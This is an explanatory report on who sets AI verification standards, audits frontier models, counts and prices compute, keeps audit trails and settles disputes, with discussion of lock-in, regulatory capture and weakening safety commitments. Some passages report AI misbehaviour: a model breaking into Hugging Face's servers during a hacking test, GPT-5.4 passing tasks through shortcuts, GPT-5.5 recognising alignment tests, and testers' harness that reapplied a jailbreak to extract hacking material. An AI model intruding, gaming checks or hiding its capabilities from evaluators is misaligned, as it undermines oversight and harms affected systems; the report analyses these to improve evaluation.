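# Who should set AI verification standards, count and price compute, keep audit trails and settle disputes

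## What has to be checked, and who checks it now

AI verification means checking whether statements about an AI system are true. Most of these statements come from the company that built the system. It may tell customers that the system refuses to help with weapons, tell a regulator how much computing power the training took, or deny that the system was involved in a break-in. Other people act on these statements, usually with no way to check them.

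AI systems occasionally produce output that a machine can check. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, gives the example of an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Anyone can download its proofs and check them by machine in minutes. Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, complains that engineering, biotechnology and defence have nothing comparable. There is no such check for the claim that a model is safe to release either, so people have to write a standard, audit the developer against it, count the computing power, keep a record of what the system did, and settle disagreements. Someone also has to put a price on computing power, because large contracts now depend on it. As of December 2026, developers do much of this work themselves, and the law has only begun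 to assign it to others.

### The terms

People in the field use "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. It defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and evaluation as measuring or describing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Testing how often a model writes working malicious code is evaluation, while confirming the developer's statement that it does so less than 1% of the time is verification. Verifying that statement will usually involve an evaluation.

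An audit is an examination by an outside party, with access to non-public information, that ends in a stated finding. A researcher who tests a chatbot through its public website has evaluated it but not audited it, because she has not seen the training records or the versions that the company uses only internally. A verification standard is a written rule saying what evidence, test and threshold a claim must meet. "Frontier" models are those at or near the most capable level of the time, which Brundage and colleagues take to mean no more than a year behind the best. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models.

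Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Its smallest unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. People who rent chips count hours of chip time instead.

Compute gets so much attention because it is easier to check than almost anything else about a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, holds that current techniques do not let outsiders reliably verify a frontier model's inner workings, but that the amount and location of compute can be verified now or in the near future. Large training runs need data centres full of chips, which are hard to hide, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. A compute figure measures the size of a run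 but is a poor guide to what the model will do. Brundage and colleagues therefore define the frontier by capability, because it bears more directly on risk.

"Compute claim" can mean two things. A claim about compute is a statement of how much compute somebody used, where and for what. Compute accounting deals with these statements, which can be true or false. A claim to compute is a contract that gives its holder either chip time or a payment that depends on the price of chip time. Pricing deals with these contracts, which people judge by what they are worth and whether the other side will honour them.

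### One release, six jobs

Suppose a developer, Marlow (the company and all its figures are invented), wants to release a new model. Marlow announces that the model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon.

Before anyone can check that, somebody has to decide and write down how skilled the novice is, how long they get, whether the testers use the model with its safeguards on or a version without them, and what score is too high. These decisions make up the standard, and two reasonable people could make very different ones. Even a precise standard doesn't guarantee a good test. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

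The next step is an audit, in which an outside team obtains the model, reads Marlow's internal test results, interviews staff and reports whether the claim meets the standard. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most third-party assessments fell well short of this because they relied on public information and public products. When developers did give assessors more access, they usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw, and they had substantial influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessors could publish. Audits also differ in how much the auditors take on trust, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show the difference. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, so even a careful finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

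Marlow must also say how much compute it used. It ran 40,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the run averaged 40% of that, so the total was about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the last 30 days went on a separate stage of training and Marlow left them out, its figure would drop to 9.7 × 10²⁵. That would put the model just below the threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which covers models above 10²⁶ operations. The law does count later training, but checking whether the last stage really lasted 30 days requires Marlow's own logs.

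The same run uses 96 million chip-hours, which cost $288 million at $3 an hour. A 10% rise in rents would add nearly $29 million. A company may want to fix its price in advance, and a lender who has taken chips as security may want protection against a fall in prices. Both need a price index, a published market price for chip time that they can write into a contract. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the exchange operator CME Group planned to sell futures, contracts that pay out according to a later price, on the rents of two Nvidia chips from 5 October. Regulatory approval did not come in time, according to Campbell in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*.

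Six weeks after the release, another company finds an intruder on its servers and suspects Marlow's model. To find out, investigators need an audit trail, a time-ordered record of what the system and the people running it did, complete enough for others to reconstruct events. In a similar case in 2026, a system using OpenAI's models found a security hole during a test of hacking ability and got into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Taylor's account, Hugging Face found the intruder and shut it out, and five days later OpenAI worked out that one of its own tests was the source. The UN board's brief suggests making audit trails hard to falsify, possibly using cryptography, since a record that its keeper can secretly edit is of little use to anyone else.

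Finally, the auditor reports that the model does help novices, and Marlow objects that the test was unfair. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the conclusions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that an auditor must be able to stand by the evidence when a developer disputes a finding or pushes to narrow its scope. (Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would probably gain business from stricter rules for auditors.) Both are sound rules for discussions between the two sides, but if they can't agree, somebody still has to decide whether the release goes ahead.

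### Who could do the work

Developers hold most of the evidence and employ most of the people who can interpret it. In August, Fortune (2026) published an argument that this expertise should over time exist outside the companies as well. Developers also write guidance together through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), which has published a technical report on how third-party assessment should work. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body of their own to test advanced models before release.

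National governments can pass laws, and some also test models. The US testing centre, long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine models before release, sometimes with the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for three years. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers developers expertise and says the institute does not want to mandate requirements.

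Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write technical rules by committee and consensus, which takes years. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, does similar work. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary.

Private auditors range from small research groups that specialise in frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, to accounting and cybersecurity firms with more experience of auditing than of AI. Some reformers want governments to license these auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a page by Fathom, which advocates the idea, describes a scheme in which government sets the outcomes that count as safe, competing IVOs check whether systems meet them, and developers opt in to gain a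 trusted signal and legal clarity.

Insurers could make an audit a condition of cover, as they do with fire inspections. So far they have had no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and some exclude harm from AI altogether. Index publishers compile chip rental prices into a single figure, and exchanges run the markets that would use it. *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that exchanges including Nodal and Architect were still seeking approval in mid-November to list compute futures. International bodies matter most where rival states would not trust each other's auditors. The UN's scientific advisers have described how such checks might work, but the UN has no inspectors for AI. The European Union, which has some of the powers of a government, has a binding AI Act.

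### The position in December 2026

| Job | Who does it now | Does a law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Developers, in their own safety frameworks; the Frontier Model Forum and NIST offer voluntary guidance | Partly. Several laws make developers disclose how they assess risk, but leave them much of the choice of tests and pass marks |
| Auditing | Private evaluators under contract to developers; US and UK government testers by agreement | Illinois will, every year, from 1 January 2028 |
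| Counting the compute | Developers, from their own logs | Indirectly. Some laws apply only above a compute threshold, so developers have to know their total |
| Pricing the compute | Private index publishers | No. Financial regulators do oversee futures that use an index |
| Keeping the audit trail | Developers, on their own systems | Partly. Several laws require incident reports, and Illinois has rules for retaining audit results |
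| Settling disputes | Developer and auditor between themselves; state officials and courts when someone breaks a statute | No special forum for technical disputes |

The field is thus partly regulated, and the law covers disclosure best. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess their risks and publish how they manage them. Under older law, an AI company that lies to its investors about safety can also face a fraud case.

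Illinois goes beyond disclosure and also requires outside audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the state attorney general and the emergency management agency will enforce the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models everywhere. That is a fair description of the disclosure rules, which closely resemble one another, but it fits auditing less well because only Illinois requires audits, and that requirement is more than a year from taking effect.

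California has begun regulating AI auditors. One new law, SB 813, asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Another, AB 1405, creates a register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, Transparency Coalition welcomes these measures as groundwork. That description is accurate, because a register of auditors does not require any developer to hire one.

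At the federal level nearly everything is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June asks developers for about a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported. Three months later the administration had still not published the framework for those reviews, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other groups in a letter asking the President to release it. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that commits them to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to the companies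 to police themselves. The accord does not define who qualifies as an evaluator or what independence requires, so, as Desai points out, two signatories could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour.

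## How the fastest developers come to set the rules

The White House accord lets developers choose their own evaluators and tests, and many of those tests already exist. The fastest developers are the few whose practices predate any public rule or shared standard. They had to decide whether their models were safe to release before any law specified how, and they wrote down their procedures for deciding. Other companies copied parts of these procedures, and lawmakers then built on them.

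### From house rule to law

Safety frameworks have gone furthest along this path. In these, a company sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what protections it will add when a model has them. The idea came from METR, a research group that OpenAI credits with first proposing "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic adopted one in September 2023 to govern its own decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level.

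Publishing the policy made it easy to copy. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks too. Once that many companies have frameworks, a business customer can ask any supplier for one, and a supplier without one looks careless.

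Lawmakers then started from the frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. They had good reason to, because they could see that companies were already able to comply, and they did not have to settle technical questions that specialists still disagreed on.

By this stage it is hard to change the standard without the first mover's consent. The company's influence comes from having years of results in the existing format and from employing the people who can tell a legislature whether a different rule would work, though no statute gives it a veto. A company has complete control over its own framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created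 to elect some of its directors.

OpenAI is now trying to start the same process with a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next word or word fragment is, on average, as uncertain for the model as choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published some of the company's internal figures and argued that developers should compare themselves by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI offered a starting point for such standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

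Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures, as did a METR researcher he quotes. The researcher doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing AI development but thought it much better than compute alone, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same compute. Perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model splits that text into fragments. If rivals adopt the measure, everyone else will have to accept the choices of whoever fixed those details first.

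### Lock-in

A worse standard can win even when adopters are careful and unbiased. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a choice between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Standards often improve with adoption too, because auditors get more practice with a popular standard and have more past results to compare.

Suppose standard A is worth 10 to a user on its own, standard B is worth 12, and each existing adopter of a standard adds 1 to its value. A came out first and has 5 adopters when B appears. The next user would get 15 from A and 12 from B, so they choose A, which makes A worth 16 to the following user. B never gains an adopter, although everyone would have been better off if B had come first.

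| Adopters of A when B appears | Value of A to the next user | Value of B to the next user | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | B |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | Either |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | A |
| 15 | 25 | 12 | A |

Going back is even harder. When A has twenty users, each gets 29 from it: 10, plus 1 for each of the other nineteen. If all twenty moved to B, each would get 31, but a user who moved alone would get only 12. At least nineteen would have to move together to be better off than they were with A.

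In Arthur's own model, neither technology has a head start. Users with different tastes arrive in random order, and if enough people who like A happen to come early, A gets so far ahead that even people who prefer B choose it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* shows that this early luck can decide the final market shares, whereas in most random processes it averages out. The winner isn't necessarily the better technology, and ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. Expectations can strengthen the effect, since people who think A will win have a reason to choose it now.

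This depends on how much each adopter adds. If each added 0.1 instead of 1, A would need more than twenty adopters to beat B. Lock-in is therefore a serious risk when people need to use the same thing, such as a format for audit logs or a test whose scores they want to compare. It is a smaller risk for company frameworks, which nobody else has to share. Anthropic, for example, has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026.

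The Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows how quickly adoption can grow. MCP is a common format for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Anthropic released it in November 2024. As more tools supported MCP, it became more useful to the makers of AI systems, whose support in turn made it more useful to toolmakers. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support in April. The first version had no standard way for a remote server to check who was connecting. The maintainers added one in March, after developers had already built many servers without it.

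In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block inside the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. MCP's existing maintainers kept control of technical decisions. Rivals can now build on MCP without relying on Anthropic's goodwill, which removes much of the danger of one company owning it. A safety standard would be harder to hand over, because everyone who adopted MCP wanted their products to connect, whereas a developer may gain from a safety test that is easy to pass.

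### Capture

Capture means that a rule-maker or checker comes to serve the interests of the companies it should be checking. Finance has well-known examples in credit ratings and the LIBOR interest rate. In AI, the best-documented case that comes close is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The site uses the votes to calculate a score for each model. It began in 2023 as an academic project, and within two years its ranking had become the usual way to compare chatbots.

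In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the Arena let some developers test many unreleased variants of a model and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. They saw no academic lab doing the same and concluded that only certain developers knew they could.

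Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. If luck in the voting gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, a single model's score will be right on average, but the best score among 27 identical models will be about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, as they should for identical models. The experiment shows that luck can move a model several places, but two copies are too few to show how much developers usually gain. The paper's simulations don't establish this either, because one passage gives the gain as about 100 points from ten variants and another gives it as about 50 from twenty.

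Popular developers also got more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the Arena's contests, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared less than a third. Such data is useful for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. So a developer can climb the ranking by learning what Arena voters like, without making a better model. (Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the site.)

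The Arena first replied that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison objected on his blog that developers can still test dozens of models and release whichever scores best. In a longer response, the Arena promised to state openly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark which models it has retired. It also disputed several of the paper's claims and argued that the bias fades quickly as new votes come in. When a developer has tested more than ten models in parallel, the Arena will now call the score provisional until 2,000 new votes have arrived.

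New votes correct for luck, but not for a developer choosing a variant because it suits Arena voters, or for the unequal shares of data. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the problems grew out of a series of concessions to large developers, and don't accuse the organisers of bad faith. A small organisation that needs the best-known models on its site will find such concessions hard to refuse.

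Boeing's own employees did part of the regulator's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets engineers on a manufacturer's payroll certify much of a new aircraft design on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and the FAA staff who decided on pilot training did not learn of the change. False sensor readings set off MCAS on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

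The House transportation committee found in a September 2020 report that Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew that a pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to react to the software, with results he called catastrophic, but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure. One aircraft can't show how often delegation fails, and flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on it. But the FAA had detailed design rules and the power to ground aircraft, and it still missed the problem. American officials who deal with frontier AI have no comparable rules.

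### Competition that loosens commitments

Safety work takes time and computing power, so a developer that does more of it than its rivals may fall behind them. In August 2026, OpenAI gave a figure for the extra computing power that one safety measure needs. It now monitors the internal activity of its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. Constantin reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. On the same chips, a training stage that used to take 100 days would take about 120.

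Both OpenAI and Anthropic have planned for rivals that won't bear such costs. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them, and a company can cut its safeguards a long way and still be stricter than a rival that has almost none.

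OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it reported that the company's new model had reached the critical level for hacking ability. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its newer training safeguards.

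Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

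The policy does commit Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is where a promise to delay would matter most. In other cases, Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider pausing" but does not promise to.

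Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. The policy makes it harder to use rivals as an excuse. When a decision to go ahead rests largely on the risk that other companies' models already pose, Anthropic must publish a comparison with those companies, and both the board and the Trust have to approve.

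Conditional promises have a practical weakness, though, because a developer can rarely see what its rivals are doing. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Independent checks on every developer's safeguards would strengthen these promises, since each company could see whether the others were keeping theirs.

### A law that enforces the company's own words

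California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves room for this kind of loosening. It requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law lists the topics the framework has to cover, including risk thresholds, protections and the use of outside assessors, but the developer sets the thresholds and decides how much protection is enough.

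This improves on a voluntary pledge because a company that breaks its word can now face a penalty. But the risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. If Marlow, the invented developer, promises that an outside team will test every model for at least 30 days before release, anyone with the dates can tell whether it kept its word, but if it promises "appropriate external testing", the attorney general will struggle to prove a violation.

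A developer can also keep its stricter promises separate from the framework it publishes to comply with the law. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Its Preparedness Framework remains separate and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's terms in separate compliance documents. Developers have ordinary legal reasons to do this, since a statute may define "catastrophic risk" differently from a company's own policy. But this also lets a developer weaken its best-known safety promises without changing the framework that California enforces.

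The developer can rewrite even that framework. When it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. The main problem with company frameworks today is therefore how easily companies can change them, not lock-in.

### The case for letting them go first

Only the fastest developers have frontier training runs, so only they can find out whether a monitoring system works on one and what it costs. They can also see that a test has become too easy, or that a model has learned to recognise it, long before an outsider with ordinary access could. They can then replace the test in days, far faster than a formal standards body could.

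It is also unclear who else would do the job. Anthropic wants outside experts to review its risk reports, but it found no well-established organisations or procedures for this and calls its own arrangement an experiment. Even in aviation, a much older industry, the regulator relies on companies to do some of its certification work. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending this delegation would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept the system but gave the FAA the power to approve each engineer who acts for it.

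If the fastest developers didn't set standards, there would probably be none, because models would come out anyway. A company's own scheme can also come to serve everyone, as Certificate Transparency did after Google engineers started it to expose false website certificates. And critics can improve an imperfect standard. Singh and colleagues could find the Arena's faults partly because the Arena had published so much of its data.

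These are strong reasons to let developers write the first draft of a test, but much weaker reasons to let a developer decide alone whether it has passed. Even the company that knows a model best can misjudge it. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring was not running on it because, by Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

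A first mover's standard does little harm if people can easily leave it. If anyone could convert results between standards A and B in the example, A's five adopters would count for both, and the next user would compare 15 with 17 and choose B. To make such conversion possible, developers would have to publish or share a test's raw results along with the score, so that someone with a better method could rescore older models.

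Outsiders also need to see the results that a developer would prefer to leave out. Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Requiring every result to be published would also suit safety tests. A developer that ran a test five times would report all five results.

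Whoever controls the pass mark should gain nothing from lowering it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, could keep the exceptions that let them weaken their safeguards when a careless rival goes ahead, if an outside body had to agree that the rival had done so and that weaker safeguards were justified. That body would have to decide quickly, or developers would have good reason to ignore it.

Such conditions are easiest to impose early. Winning the next user for B takes a subsidy of just over 3 when A has five adopters, but more than 13 when A has fifteen.

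## Who writes verification standards

Anyone who drafts a verification standard has to decide what the developer is claiming, what evidence counts, what conditions the test runs under, what result is good enough, and when to revise the standard. These choices often matter more to whether a model passes than the work of the auditor who applies them.

### From a claim to a standard

Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, claims that its new model is no use to hackers. That claim is too vague to test, so Marlow and its auditor agree on a narrower one, that the model succeeds at a certain class of harmful task less than 5% of the time. They define the class as taking control, without human help, of a server that has a publicly known security flaw. This definition doesn't cover a model that fails alone but succeeds when a competent person corrects its mistakes.

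They choose new trials as evidence over Marlow's own results or expert opinion. The auditor picks 60 servers at random from a private collection and gives the model one attempt at each. The auditor uses a private collection because the model's training data may include solutions to published tasks.

The model fails all 60 attempts, but its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 5%, the probability of 60 failures would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. The exact upper bound is 4.9%, the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05. When a test has no successes, statisticians can approximate this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which here gives 3/60, or 5%.

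A single success would raise the upper bound to about 7.7%, and Marlow would fail. This rule would often fail good models, because one with a true success rate of only 1% has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 trials. If the auditor instead ran 181 trials and allowed up to four successes, a pass would support the 5% claim equally well. The larger test would cost more, but the 1% model would pass it about 96% of the time.

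The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that every task is possible. If the auditor used six servers ten times each, and the model always got the same result on the same server, the test would contain only six independent trials, and six failures would give an upper bound of 39%. If a configuration error made 20 of the 60 servers impossible to attack, only 40 trials would count, and the bound would be 7.2%.

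Statistics can't determine whether a 5% success rate is low enough. At that rate, criminals who made 100,000 attempts would get 5,000 servers. Most people would want a far lower rate for help with a biological weapon, and trials alone may not be able to establish one. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success. A standard for rare catastrophes therefore needs other evidence too, such as tests of the safeguards around the model.

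Finally, the standard needs a revision date and its results need an expiry date, since developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate should lapse or drop to a lower grade when the developer materially changes the model or its safeguards. People in the field have yet to agree on how large a change must be to count as material.

### Tools, time and budget

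Marlow's auditor gave the model one attempt at each server. Suppose the true success rate is 2% per attempt, so that Marlow's claim is correct. A real attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked, the chance of getting in rises quickly:

| Attempts allowed per server | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 18% |
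| 50 | 64% |

The claim is true if the standard allows one or two attempts but false if it allows three, so whoever writes the standard can get the answer they want without cheating.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples of how much such choices matter. Many involve the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. On OpenAI's own hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that condensed earlier work so the model could keep track of a long task. When Britain's AISI raised the budget in one hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the test didn't establish how well the model could do.

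Attackers can also build their own harnesses. AISI's testers found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, then wrote software that reapplied it at every step. This got the model to produce forbidden hacking material across the harmful requests OpenAI had supplied. A test that used only simple prompts could have missed how serious the weakness was.

Scoring also affects results. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

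A model may also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do when it thought nobody was testing it. Apollo could see this only because OpenAI had shared the model's reasoning.

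A developer can more easily support a claim that its model can't do something harmful if the test uses a weak harness, a small budget or a model that refuses the tasks. OpenAI wants evaluators to report these conditions and to describe a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the budget runs out. This advice is good, and it works against OpenAI's short-term interest because stronger tests are more likely to find dangerous abilities.

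OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models to run at least one baseline test in Codex, its own coding product, and suggests Codex as a possible common harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. It makes sense to test OpenAI's models in the software its customers use, but making Codex the common harness could put rivals' models at a disadvantage, and the lock-in described earlier would make Codex hard to replace. Standard setters can keep a standard replaceable by announcing changes and retesting models, as METR did when it expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software.

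### Formal committees

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its voting members are national standards bodies, which each have one vote and send experts from companies, universities and governments. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

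The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and auditors already certify companies against it. Neither it nor the committee's specification for judging the quality of AI systems sets a pass mark for a model. According to AI Standards Hub's summary, the specification offers guidelines but "does not state exact metrics and thresholds" because these vary from system to system. Dozens of countries can agree on a procedure that suits both chatbots and factory cameras much more easily than on a threshold. In Marlow's case, such a standard would help the auditor plan and document the test, but someone else would have to choose the 60 trials, the single attempt and the 5%.

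Europe's equivalent committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, has more legal weight because it writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching requirements of the Act. Few companies will want to use the other ways of proving compliance that the Act allows.

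In May 2023 the Commission asked for these standards by 30 April 2025. The committee missed the deadline, and in spring 2025 its chair said the work would run into 2026. That October the parent organisations took exceptional measures to speed up the work. They assigned small groups to finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed publication without a separate final vote if a draft did well enough in the earlier round of comments and voting. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The EU has meanwhile postponed the duties that the standards support.

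Because of the delay, companies didn't know what they would have to do, and the people the rules should protect had to wait. The shortcuts may save months, but they remove a chance for national bodies to object.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (January 2025) that 55% of the 143 committee members it counted worked for companies or consultancies, and 9% came from civil society. These figures show who can afford to take part, since employers generally pay for their experts' time and travel. They are weaker evidence of who gets their way, because members work by consensus, national bodies cast the formal votes, and companies often disagree with each other. Unions and consumer groups have a right to take part under EU rules, but they don't vote. A committee also needs people who have built the systems in question, and most of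 them work for companies.

JTC 21's standards deal mainly with high-risk uses such as hiring and lending. For frontier models, the EU relies on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in less than a year, with comments from developers and civil society groups. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Its drafting suggests that an open process can be much faster than a formal committee.

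### Government testers

The US testing centre, CAISI, has more access to unreleased models than any committee does. Digital Policy Alert reports that CAISI's May agreements with three developers allow staff from across the government to join its tests through a task force on AI and national security. This gives officials the practical experience needed to write a good standard.

So far the public has learned little from it. Officials finished the framework for the June order's voluntary reviews by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor, and it was expected to follow the testing already under way. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. Companies that were not at that meeting could not know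 what the reviews would involve.

The government has good reasons to keep some material secret. Published test questions can end up in training data, and questions about biological weapons could help someone build one. But the government could keep the questions private and still publish the claims it tests, the budget it allows and the result that would worry it.

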